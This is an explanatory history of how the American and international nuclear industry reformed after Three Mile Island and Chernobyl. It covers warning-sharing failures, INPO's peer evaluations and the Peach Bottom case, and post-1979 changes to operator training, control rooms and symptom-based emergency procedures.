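# How the nuclear power industry learned from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

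## How nuclear plants are run, regulated and kept safe

Nuclear power plants make electricity from the heat of splitting uranium atoms. Two accidents changed how the industry deals with danger. In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, melted after a valve stuck open. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded during a test and sent radioactive material far into Europe. Before each accident, milder events at other plants had shown the weakness that later wrecked the reactor. The main questions in the history of nuclear safety since 1979 are why companies and governments still had accidents despite such warnings, and what they built afterwards so that someone would act on the next one.

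Ignorance was only part of the problem in the American case. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed eight investigations of the 1979 accident and concluded in *Three Mile Island* (1980) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. The NRC's own historians, Walker and Wellock (2010), write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and that nobody had absorbed the information or passed it on.

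### Heat, shutdown and barriers

Makers of nuclear fuel press uranium oxide into pellets and seal them inside long metal tubes called cladding. Thousands of these tubes, side by side, form the core. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fragments fly apart and heat the fuel, and the split frees more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. The heat makes steam, which drives a turbine that turns a generator.

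In a boiling-water reactor, steam forms around the fuel. The Soviet RBMK, the type at Chernobyl, boils its water in channels that run through a stack of graphite. In a pressurized-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, high pressure keeps the water around the fuel liquid, and that water heats a separate circuit where steam forms. A tank on the high-pressure circuit, the pressurizer, holds the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above the water, and a relief valve lets steam out if the pressure climbs too far. Control-room operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole circuit held, but the level can be misleading. If the relief valve sticks open, the pressure drops, water elsewhere in the circuit begins to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rises while the reactor is losing water.

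Control rods absorb neutrons. In a scram, or rapid shutdown, the rods drop into the core and the chain reaction stops. The fuel stays hot, though, because the radioactive fragments left by earlier fissions keep releasing heat as they decay. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a training text, gives this heat as roughly 7% of the previous power right after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) gives 6 to 7% at the start and less than 1% within a day, while the European Nuclear Society's *residual heat* entry gives about 5% in the first seconds. The figures differ partly because decay heat depends on how hard the reactor had been running and for how long.

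A few per cent of a large reactor's output is still a dangerous amount of heat. By the training text's percentages, a reactor that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 210 megawatts a second after the scram, 60 after an hour and 30 after a day. Thirty megawatts will boil away roughly a thousand tonnes of water every day. If nothing removes the heat, the temperature climbs until the fuel melts, as Nuclear Power Training's *Calculation Of Decay Heat* explains. So although a scram stops the chain reaction in moments, the plant needs pumps, electricity and a supply of water for days and weeks afterwards. Emergency core cooling systems inject extra water if the normal circuit leaks.

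Several barriers separate the radioactive material from the public. The fuel pellet traps most of it, the cladding seals in what escapes from the pellet, and the steel reactor vessel and its pipes enclose the water around the fuel. Western plants surround all of this with a containment building. The inner barriers depend on cooling, and one long loss of water can make several of them fail at once. The containment building worked at Three Mile Island in 1979. Walker and Wellock report that although half the core melted, fewer than 20 curies of iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Chernobyl had no such building to stop or slow the release.

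Designers also install safety equipment in duplicate, because two pumps seldom fail on the same day. But a single event can disable both the equipment and its spares, which engineers call a common-mode failure. One example is the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, which started when a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle ignited the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the spares, because the cables ran through the same space.

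### Who is responsible for a plant

The vendor designs and sells the reactor. In the United States, the main vendors of the 1970s included Westinghouse, General Electric, and Babcock & Wilcox. The operator, usually an electric utility, runs the plant, trains the crews and holds the licence. Other firms also take part. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, two utilities applied for the licence, Babcock & Wilcox designed the reactor, Bechtel was the architect-engineer and General Electric supplied the turbine. Knowledge of how the plant behaved was spread across all of these companies from the start.

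For the first two decades of American nuclear power, the federal agency that licensed and inspected plants had a conflict of interest. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both promoting commercial reactors and protecting people from them. The AEC issued a permit to build and later a licence to operate, and it could grant the permit while safety questions were still open. In 1956 a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design, on Lake Erie. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be sure that the reactor would be safe there. The AEC issued a conditional permit anyway. Walker and Wellock quote one commissioner's worry that waiting "might delay a very important program".

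Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 solely to regulate. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC's practice still showed signs of the AEC's philosophy of promoting nuclear power, and that there were serious inadequacies in both licensing and inspection. Applicants for a licence, for example, had to analyse accidents that began with a single failure, but not those in which two systems failed independently, as happened at Three Mile Island.

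Insurers played a smaller part in nuclear power than in most other dangerous industries. In the 1950s private companies would cover up to $60 million per reactor, far more than they offered any other American industry but still too little for a severe accident. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that without government cover it would stop work on a plant it was already building. That August Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public cover. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Because the government provided almost nine-tenths of the total cover, an operator could learn little from its premium about what a severe accident would cost other people.

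### What has to happen to a warning

A precursor is an earlier, less harmful event that shows part of the sequence of a later accident. Operating experience is the much larger record of events and faults at plants, which operators and regulators collect so that other plants can act on it. When a precursor happens, it looks much like the other entries in that record. An investigator who already knows how the accident unfolded can pick it out quickly, which is a good reason to be careful with hindsight.

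The investigators of 1979 and 1980 broke the problem into parts. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the companies behind the plant had in important cases failed to acquire enough information, failed to analyse what they had, or failed to act on it. The NRC's Special Inquiry Group, whose draft findings Denton (1980) released, asked whether useful foreknowledge existed, whether anyone evaluated and distributed it properly, and whether anyone used it. Put together and divided a little more finely, these give six steps between an event at one plant and a safer plant somewhere else:

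1. Someone notices that something has gone wrong.
2. Someone analyses it correctly, including what it would mean at other plants.
3. Someone sends the finding to the people who need it.
4. The receiver understands it.
5. The receiver acts, by changing a procedure, a piece of equipment or the training.
6. Someone checks that the change has happened and that it works.

A warning has to pass through all six steps, so it can be lost even if each step is fairly reliable. If, for illustration, each step independently succeeds nine times in ten, the warning gets all the way through about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). Making one step perfect raises that only to 59%. Adding a second, independent route with the same 53% chance, such as through the regulator as well as the vendor, raises it to about 78%.

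Analyzing incidents correctly was a particular weakness in the 1970s. In the draft that Denton released, the Special Inquiry Group concluded that the industry and the NRC had reviewed incidents almost entirely as hardware problems, with little interest in what control-room operators saw or why they acted as they did. The record of past accidents did not justify this narrow focus. Staff of the President's Commission had compiled 40 reactor accidents from around the world, and human failure played a part in 17 of them, including 7 that also involved equipment failure.

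### How events were reported in the late 1970s

American operators sent the NRC written reports of unplanned events. The NRC used these licensee event reports to find safety problems, help make decisions and inform the public, according to GAO's *Reporting Unscheduled Events at Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (1979). Every quarter the NRC also published the few events that met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". The reporting system worked, but no one was clearly responsible for making sense of the reports. GAO published its review in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. It told the NRC's chairman that the agency needed to define the objectives, methods and responsibilities for assessing the reports, and needed controls to make sure it caught every safety problem in them.

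NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS Subcommittee on Evaluation of Licensee Event Reports* (1979) record a meeting of the Advisory Committee's members and consultants on licensee event reports from 22 to 24 March. The accident at Three Mile Island began four days later, on 28 March. Later that year the NRC created an independent office to analyse operating experience and feed the lessons back to plants (NRC, 1998). Uniform reporting requirements for all American plants came into force on 1 January 1984 under NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* rule.

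Warnings between countries could depend on what a vendor or a government chose to pass on. The Special Inquiry Group reconstructed one Western European case in which a warning was passed on but did not reach the people who needed it. On 20 August 1974 a turbine tripped at a Westinghouse-designed reactor at Beznau in Switzerland. Pressure rose, two relief valves opened, and one of them failed to close. The pressurizer level rose off the top of the scale while the reactor was losing water. The operators recognised the open valve within two or three minutes and closed another valve behind it. This was fortunate because emergency injection would start automatically only if pressure and pressurizer level were both low, and the level was high.

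Westinghouse's office in Brussels analysed the event and sent its report to colleagues in Pittsburgh. The analysts were satisfied because the protection systems had worked as designed, and an earlier calculation gave a crew about 50 minutes to start the injection by hand before core damage began. The engineering was sound enough, but it relied on the crew understanding what they saw. Westinghouse's guidance to utilities did not specifically warn that the level might rise, and its training simulator even showed the level falling. Westinghouse did not send the report to the AEC at the time because the plant had behaved as expected. Of the six steps, the warning passed the first, half passed the second and stopped at the third. A bulletin to Westinghouse's own customers would not have reached Three Mile Island either, because it had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, so the obvious route was through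 the AEC.

The NRC learned of Beznau only after the 1979 accident, in talks with Westinghouse employees. The Swiss government classed the information as proprietary, and the NRC at first planned to publish only a short statement that the Swiss had approved. The statement described the broken valve but left out the misleading water level, the fact that other plants most needed. The restriction was lifted after several people objected, including members of the Special Inquiry Group. But the group acknowledged, in the text that Denton released, that foreign governments would stop supplying such information if they could not trust that it would stay confidential. Every later scheme for sharing nuclear warnings has had to balance disclosure against confidentiality.

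Safety information failed to reach Soviet plants even though the state designed, ran and supervised the reactors and there was no commercial rivalry to hold it back. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a second-hand summary of the international findings, reports that as late as 1986 nobody had told the operating organisation how important it was to keep a minimum reactivity margin (roughly, enough control rod in the core), or why the RBMK was so hazardous at low power. This design information had to pass through the same steps as reports of events.

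The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that make safety an overriding priority and give safety issues the attention they warrant. According to IAEA (1998), the agency's advisory group introduced the term in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. The group set out how to judge a safety culture in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991).

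## INPO: how American utilities came to inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body in Atlanta that inspects American nuclear plants on behalf of the utilities that run them. The utilities founded it in December 1979, less than nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and they still pay for it. INPO's staff and experienced people on loan from other plants visit each site, grade it, tell the chief executive what is wrong and return to see whether anything has changed. INPO also took on the job of analyzing event reports, for which nobody had clearly been responsible before, and of checking that plants act on lessons from elsewhere.

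### Founding and the navy's influence

*The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a talk Selby gave in the autumn of 1979, describes how the plan took shape. Selby chaired Consumers Power, a Michigan utility, and said the industry acted because the nuclear option "was on trial, probably for its life". In April, eight senior utility executives formed a committee to coordinate the industry's response. A separate committee under Byron Lee of Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, concluded that the industry needed a permanent institution concerned with how companies ran their plants. W. S. Lee of Duke Power and A. J. Pfister of the Salt River Project in Arizona then led the group that designed INPO. It would set benchmarks for good operation, send independent evaluators to compare plants with those benchmarks, and accredit training. Its founders expected to need about 200 staff.

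The group designing INPO was already at work when the President's Commission reported, although Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* credits the commission with the idea. The commission helped the plan by naming INPO as a suitable body to set standards and carry out independent evaluations, as Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) recounts.

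The utilities chose a leader from the navy, which had been running reactors in submarines since the 1950s. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine. His successor, Zack Pate, had also served in the nuclear navy. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme for three decades, insisted on strict procedures, frequent examination of crews and the personal responsibility of whoever was in charge. These habits were a considerable change for the many utilities that had been running their reactors much as they ran their coal plants. Pate's later criticism of one utility was based largely on Rickover's point about personal responsibility.

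### How an evaluation works

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, but some of its papers on one plant are public. In January 1988 Pate wrote to a director of Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant and attached notes from several evaluations. The company forwarded the letter to the NRC, and it ended up in the NRC's public files.

INPO evaluates plants against written performance objectives. One objective used at Peach Bottom in 1985 was that managers and supervisors should monitor and assess what happens at the station to improve it. The team reviews the plant's data, including earlier findings, and watches people at work. Visits usually last two weeks and take place once every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. At Peach Bottom, each evaluator wrote up a finding, noted any related finding from the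 previous evaluation, and added a recommendation. The 1985 team found that managers were not involved enough in coaching staff day to day, and cited a related finding from 1984.

At the exit meeting, INPO presents the results to the company's top executives. On 3 January 1986, four days before the meeting on Peach Bottom, Pate sent the chief executive, James Everett, extracts from the evaluators' notes, with recurring problems marked in the margin. Pate told him that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". He also asked to see Everett and the chief operating officer, John Austin, privately after the meeting to discuss INPO's overall assessment. After an evaluation, the plant's leaders write a response saying what they will do. If a plant does badly, INPO holds the next evaluation sooner and may send a small team in between to check progress.

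INPO scores its overall assessment from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Chief executives learn how they compare at a closed session of INPO's annual conference, where, according to Reliabilityweb, INPO presents a forced ranking from best to worst. Claims Journal reports that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is mandatory and that the heads of poorly performing plants must answer to their peers. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about two of its coal units. INPO involves chief executives because they can provide the extra money or better people that a plant manager usually has to ask for.

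INPO has since become less tied to its two-year cycle. At a conference session in March 2026, its chief executive, Admiral Robert Willard, said that his staff now monitor plants all year and talk continuously to the plants' senior managers (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026 transcript).

### Passing on warnings

The utilities began circulating warnings before INPO opened. After the accident, their research institute set up the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center to find out what had happened and why. By the time of Selby's talk, the Center was running NOTEPAD, a computer system that could alert plants across the country to significant events. INPO took up this work in 1980 in a programme called the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network. Its engineers read incoming reports, pick out the few that matter to other plants, work out the causes and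 send recommendations to the members. When INPO's evaluators visit a plant, they ask what it did about the recommendations.

An episode at Peach Bottom shows why the follow-up matters. On 18 March 1986 the plant's control-room operators mishandled the control rods. Similar events had already happened at other plants, but the company had not trained its crews on them, so the warning had failed at the fifth of the six steps. On 14 April Pate met Everett and Austin privately in Philadelphia to complain about the event and the missing training, a kind of follow-up that was nobody's job at the time of Beznau.

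### Dividing the work with the NRC

The NRC checks whether a plant complies with its regulations, and it can fine the company or shut the reactor. INPO compares the plant with the best practice it has seen and has to rely on persuasion. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said at the March 2026 session that some plants had met every NRC requirement while INPO was already detecting a decline in their performance. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has called INPO's process "way more intrusive" than anything his own agency does. Nieh is not a neutral witness, because he has worked in the industry's oversight bodies and has used the industry's strong performance to defend cuts in inspections. But King's observation fits the difference between checking compliance and looking for excellence.

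INPO and the NRC exchange operating experience under a memorandum of understanding, and their leaders meet every year. Willard said that INPO was not very transparent with the NRC 13 years earlier, but that it now shares much more of its view of how plants are doing.

### Why utilities went along with it

INPO cannot compel anyone to join, but it says on its website that every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously. They have stayed members for financial reasons as well as out of fear.

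Congress had amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975 so that every reactor owner in the country would pay a share if an accident caused more damage than private insurance covered. Devanney, a blogger and critic of nuclear regulation, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were insuring one another, an arrangement he calls a "suicide pact". This is partly right, but the share in 1979 was at most $5 million per reactor. Losing the use of a plant would cost an owner far more, so the Act was probably a small part of the original motive for founding INPO. It became a larger part of the utilities' motive in 1988, when Congress raised the maximum share to $63 million.

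Insurance on a company's own plant gave INPO more leverage. In 1979 Selby expected that utilities would have to join INPO to get the improved coverage they were planning. By 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, would insure Philadelphia Electric only if INPO sent it every evaluation report on the company's reactors. James Ellis, a former admiral who ran INPO in the 2000s, listed insurance rates in slides for a Stanford talk as one way of holding plants to account, along with numerical grades and industry pressure. A bad evaluation could therefore cost a company money even though the public never saw it.

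The political scientist Joseph Rees offered the best-known explanation in his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). According to Reliabilityweb's summary, he argued that industry leaders believed a disaster at one plant would seriously damage all of them. A utility could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose them if a careless company turned the public against nuclear power. It therefore had good reason to want other utilities' plants inspected, and to accept inspections of its own in return.

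But depending on one another's safety does not by itself make companies cooperate. Each had a reason to save money on its own plant and rely on the others to be careful. Being ranked in front of other chief executives, and having the insurer receive a copy of the report, made that harder to get away with. A company that ignored INPO also still had to satisfy the NRC, which could shut down its reactor.

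Sharing also carried little commercial risk. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies whose prices state commissions approved, so Duke Power lost no customers by helping Commonwealth Edison. Many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, but utilities kept cooperating. In 2006 Entergy's River Bend plant had trouble controlling the chain reaction in its core, and an Exelon specialist spent a week there with the full support of his managers, although Reliabilityweb describes the two companies as competitors. This example involves only one specialist for one week, and the companies' main territories were far apart, so it is a weaker test than cooperation between companies that compete directly for the same customers.

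Finally, operating well saves utilities money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, as saying that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million.

### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

Peach Bottom, which has two working reactors in south-eastern Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO could do with a company that did not want to listen. In December 1984 its evaluators found clear signs of declining performance and told Everett and Austin that supervision, accountability and support from headquarters were weak. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5. The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent Everett a special letter afterwards. The NRC had reached a similar view, and in a June 1986 report it described "sloppy work practices and a sense of complacency".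 When INPO's evaluators returned in October, they saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that control-room operators were sleeping on shift. INPO had been right about the attitudes at the plant for more than two years, but nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that its evaluators knew about the sleeping. Engineers from General Electric exposed it. The utility had hired six of them in late 1986 to make its crews more professional, and the crews resented them. The engineers told the utility's management what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. Visiting evaluators are less likely to see operators sleeping, because a crew that knows they are on site will probably stay awake.

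Philadelphia Electric treated the scandal as a problem with the plant, but Pate thought the trouble began at headquarters. On 28 August 1987 he told a committee of the board that without fundamental changes there, improvements at Peach Bottom were unlikely to last. The company's managers still told the NRC's commissioners at a public meeting on 14 September that the problems were mainly the plant's, which the commissioners did not accept. INPO evaluated the plant again that month and gave it another 5. At the exit meeting in October, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

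In December the company refused to let INPO read the records of its internal investigation. Pate telephoned Austin and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and Austin gave way. An INPO manager then went through about seven inches of interview records, which nobody at the company had summarised or analysed in writing. Witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep and another when only one person was there while the reactors were running. Licensed control-room operators had also played video games and held rubber-band fights.

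Pate set all this out in a letter of 11 January 1988 to Robert Harrison, who chaired the board's committee. Several people at the plant had lost their jobs, Pate wrote, but apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable, and managers at other plants would draw their own conclusions from that. He warned that moving the same managers to new posts would change little. He also objected to the extra committees and independent reviewers in the company's recovery plan, because too many would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge. Pate enclosed copies for every director and asked the company to send the letter to its co-owners, its insurer and the chairman of the NRC.

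The company told the NRC later that month that its senior management accepted full responsibility. Everett and Austin both left in 1988, and by August nuclear navy veterans held the top nuclear job at the company and the top job at the plant. Lando Zech, the NRC's chairman, wrote in May that a restart would need substantial changes at all levels of the company. The NRC later fined the company and some of its employees, and allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

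INPO deserves credit for diagnosing the problem correctly and stating it plainly to the directors. But three years of bad reports had not led the company's management to act. The board's committee took up the matter only after the NRC had shut down both reactors, when each month of delay was costing the company money.

### Objections

People who lived near Peach Bottom had no way to learn in 1986 that the plant had earned INPO's lowest grade. Defenders of confidentiality reply that staff will admit mistakes more readily if their words stay out of newspapers and courts, and that the NRC publishes its own assessments anyway. The first argument is plausible for engineers and control-room crews but less convincing for senior managers, since Philadelphia Electric's were as defensive with INPO in private as they were with the NRC in public. The insurer's access is an example of an intermediate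 arrangement, in which an outsider with money at stake can see the report without it being made public.

INPO is also an industry judging itself. Its board consists of chief executives and other senior executives, according to slides posted by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO's answer, in the same slides, is that companies help develop the standards but INPO decides. Rees's argument gives another reason to trust INPO, because the other members suffer if it is soft on a bad plant. That incentive works best when one company is much worse than the rest. It protects less against a mistake that all the companies share, since the visiting evaluators come from plants that make it too.

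Devanney makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the NRC's, but that the institute pursues safety without regard for cost, charges dues about as large as a plant's liability premium, and answers to big utilities with little interest in welcoming new competitors. He would repeal the Price-Anderson Act and let plants choose among competing inspectors, provided the insurers approved of them. Merchant shipping works similarly. But a plant would prefer a lenient inspector, so the plan depends on strict insurers, and an insurer has reason to be strict only about losses it would have to pay for. As in the 1950s, those may be a small part of the total damage from an accident.

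Devanney also claims that the NRC could disappear tomorrow and the plants would not deteriorate, because INPO would prevent it. Peach Bottom is strong evidence against this, since INPO rated the plant a 5 and then a 4, and the reactors kept running until the NRC closed them. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for the oil industry in 2010, and its co-chairman, William Reilly, told Claims Journal that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. Industry inspection and federal regulation can also fail together, as they did at Davis-Besse before 2002.

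### The new reactor companies

The NRC has, in turn, begun to rely on INPO. In May 2026 Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's trade association, said that changes to the NRC's oversight would cut its baseline inspections by 40%, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). Nieh has justified the reductions by citing the industry's own safety culture. That argument is reasonable for companies that INPO has evaluated for decades, but it hardly applies to a company that has never run a reactor.

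Dozens of such companies, many of them Silicon Valley start-ups, now want to build reactors. Camacho reported in April 2026 that of nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo said it hoped to join, perhaps within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy would not commit to joining but left the possibility open. Radiant and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares and Valar Atomics did not reply.

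The companies have some reasons to hesitate. INPO developed its methods around large conventional reactors, as Place concedes, and a reactor a hundredth of the size with a different coolant may need different methods. Many of the firms have only designs on paper. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers question any cost that does not directly add to profit, and that they have not seen the gains in reliability that persuaded the older utilities. The NRC is reducing its inspections partly because of INPO, but an adviser to Aalo said it was too early for the company to commit fully to INPO's framework before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors.

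INPO has responded with persuasion, inviting newcomers onto an advisory committee that can influence how it works. Place has also presented membership as good business. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that INPO was eager to show how a focus on safety had put its members, and new entrants, in a position to grow. Place also argues, as Rees did, that a significant accident at any plant, including a newcomer's, would cause trouble for the entire industry. This argument is weaker for a start-up, which has no fleet of working reactors to lose and may run out of money long before any accident happens.

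On 21 July 2026, INPO accepted TerraPower, which Bill Gates helped to found, as its first operating member from the new generation of reactor companies. TerraPower was an easier case than most because it already belonged to the supplier programme and is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming under an NRC construction permit. It expects to finish the plant in 2030, according to TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026).

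The smaller companies are moving faster. Antares and Valar had started sustained chain reactions in test reactors by late June (POWER, 2026), and Aalo followed in July. The Department of Energy authorised these tests, which carry much less risk than a commercial plant at full power. But Aalo plans its first commercial deployment for 2028, according to Nuclear News' *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. By then it will probably need insurance, and insurers treat INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

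## How operator training and emergency procedures were rebuilt

According to the President's Commission, equipment failures started the accident at Three Mile Island, but the people running the plant, whose training had left them unprepared, turned "what should have been a minor incident" into a partial meltdown. The Commission put little blame on the control-room crew and instead criticized the system that had trained them, which it called "shallow", "deficient" and "inadequate", as Time's *Energy* recalled a year after the accident. Over the next fourteen years, the NRC and the utilities replaced most of that system.

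### Training before 1979

Walker and Wellock recount that the Atomic Energy Commission drafted its first rules on control-room operators' qualifications soon after the 1954 Act. By the 1970s, licence candidates had to pass a written examination and an operating test. The rules set no minimum level of education. They required only a passing average, so a candidate could fail the part on emergency procedures and still get a licence.

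Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran Three Mile Island, met the NRC's training standards, and its candidates scored above the national average. This was more worrying than if the company had been careless, because other utilities could also meet the standards and still have crews who were just as unprepared.

A training simulator is a copy of a control room with a computer in place of the reactor. Few plants had their own in 1979. Metropolitan Edison sent its crews to one that Babcock & Wilcox ran in Lynchburg, Virginia, where licensed operators typically trained for about a week a year. The crews practised accidents with one main cause, such as a large broken pipe, but not several failures at once. Loring Mills, a spokesman for INPO, told Time that the industry had been training people to run plants "as if they always ran correctly".

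More simulator training in Lynchburg would not have helped operators much, because before the accident the simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. Simulators of the period had to run in real time on slow computers, so they used simplified models that poorly represented boiling outside the pressurizer. Westinghouse's simulator had a similar fault. Practice on these machines probably made crews trust the pressurizer level more than they should have.

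Crews also learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely with water. Without the cushion of steam, a small change in temperature can cause a damaging jump in pressure. This rule is good advice in normal operation but dangerous when the reactor is leaking.

### Procedures that do not depend on the right diagnosis

The emergency procedures of 1979 were event-based. A plant had one procedure for a loss of coolant, another for a broken steam pipe and so on, and the crew had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, adds that even a crew who chose correctly got little help if the equipment named in the procedure was missing or broken.

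At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam circuit at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to show that it had closed, but the light indicated only that the signal to close had been sent.

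The crew now had to recognise a loss of coolant. Their procedure led them to expect pressure and pressurizer level to fall together, but the level was rising. Emergency injection started automatically after two minutes. The crew thought the reactor had too much water and cut the injection back less than five minutes into the accident. Nobody closed the second valve, behind the one that had stuck, for more than two hours.

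Operators using a symptom-based procedure first check whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether there is enough water to cool the fuel, and whether the heat has somewhere to go. If any check fails, they follow the steps for correcting that problem, whatever caused it.

For reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, the most useful symptom is the subcooling margin, which is how far the coolant water is below its boiling point at the current pressure. At the plant's normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 340°C, well above the coolant's temperature. Six minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped to about 1,350 pounds per square inch. Water boils at about 306°C at that pressure, and the coolant was already that hot, so the margin was zero.

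Under the new procedures, a crew that loses the subcooling margin runs emergency injection at full flow until the margin returns, even if the pressurizer looks full. They don't have to know that a valve is stuck. They still have to find the leak, but they can do so while the core is under water. The President's Commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been relatively insignificant if the staff had left the emergency cooling on. The crew there had the temperature and pressure readings to work out the margin, but no meter displayed it and they had not been trained to watch for it.

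Symptom-based procedures still include diagnosis. In Westinghouse's version, the crew try to identify the accident because they can usually recover faster if they know what has broken. The IAEA likewise describes emergency procedures in which the crew diagnose the situation by following a predefined logical process. Under the Westinghouse procedures, someone also keeps checking six critical safety functions, such as core cooling, and the crew stop what they are doing if one of them is in serious danger. A crew can still get the diagnosis wrong, but the mistake is much less likely to go unnoticed while the core overheats.

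Writing the procedures took years. Utilities with similar reactors formed owners' groups to work with their vendors, as Selby reported in 1979. The groups used computer analyses of accidents to write general guidelines, which each utility then adapted to its own plant. The NRC did not want to rely entirely on the vendors' calculations, and its *Task I.C* describes a plan for the agency to analyse selected events itself and compare the results. When NRC inspectors examined the finished procedures in 1988, they still found some that were hard to follow or that the utility had not tested properly.

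### The control room and the people in it

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes at Three Mile Island, and the crew could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind. Gauges that would have indicated that the valve was open were on a panel behind the main controls.

The utilities' Nuclear Safety Analysis Center reconstructed the accident from instrument charts and a data logger, which Selby said gave a more complete record than the crew had at the time. The Center counted about two dozen contributing factors and thought that a small change in almost any of them would have prevented the damage. Selby warned against trying to fix them all because some fixes would interfere with others. His concern was fair, since the control room already had too many alarms.

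The NRC required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open, and the Center held a workshop on acoustic monitors, which can detect flow through a valve by its sound. The NRC also required a meter for the subcooling margin and a single display of the most important safety readings. Every operator had to review its whole control room for controls and instruments that could mislead people. Most fixes were modest, such as better labels and regrouped alarms, because rebuilding a control room would have required a long, expensive shutdown.

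The NRC also required a shift technical adviser on every shift, someone with a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent knowledge, and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. The adviser did not work the controls and was supposed to stand back and think about what was happening. But a young engineer with no authority over the crew might have trouble persuading a supervisor who had spent twenty years in power plants. In 1985 the NRC allowed utilities to give the job to a licensed senior member of the crew. This made the crew more likely to listen to the adviser, but it also made the adviser less independent, and more likely to share any mistaken view the crew had of the accident.

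Candidates for a licence now had to score at least 70% in every part of the written examination and 80% overall, so they could no longer make up for ignorance of emergency procedures with high marks elsewhere. The examination also covered more of the physics of heat and flowing water.

Simulators took longer to fix. NRC's *Task I.A.4* aimed to train crews realistically on "multiple permutations and combinations of failures and errors" and to make them better at diagnosis. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 directed the NRC to write requirements for simulator training. In 1987 the NRC ruled that operating tests would have to take place on a simulator that matched the candidate's plant or on a substitute it had approved. Most operating companies bought their own simulators. American crews now typically spend one week in every five or six in training, much of it on the simulator.

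### Accrediting the training

Before 1979 many companies largely taught whatever the licensing examination covered. The systematic approach to training instead starts with an analysis of what the job involves. The company uses this to set learning objectives, designs lessons to meet them and tests the trainees. It then looks at how they perform at work and corrects the course.

INPO began accrediting training programmes against this approach in the early 1980s. In September 1985 the industry set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which brought together INPO's training work, the utilities' training centres and a separate accrediting board. The board includes people from universities and from training outside the nuclear industry, as well as NRC nominees. It can put a weak programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

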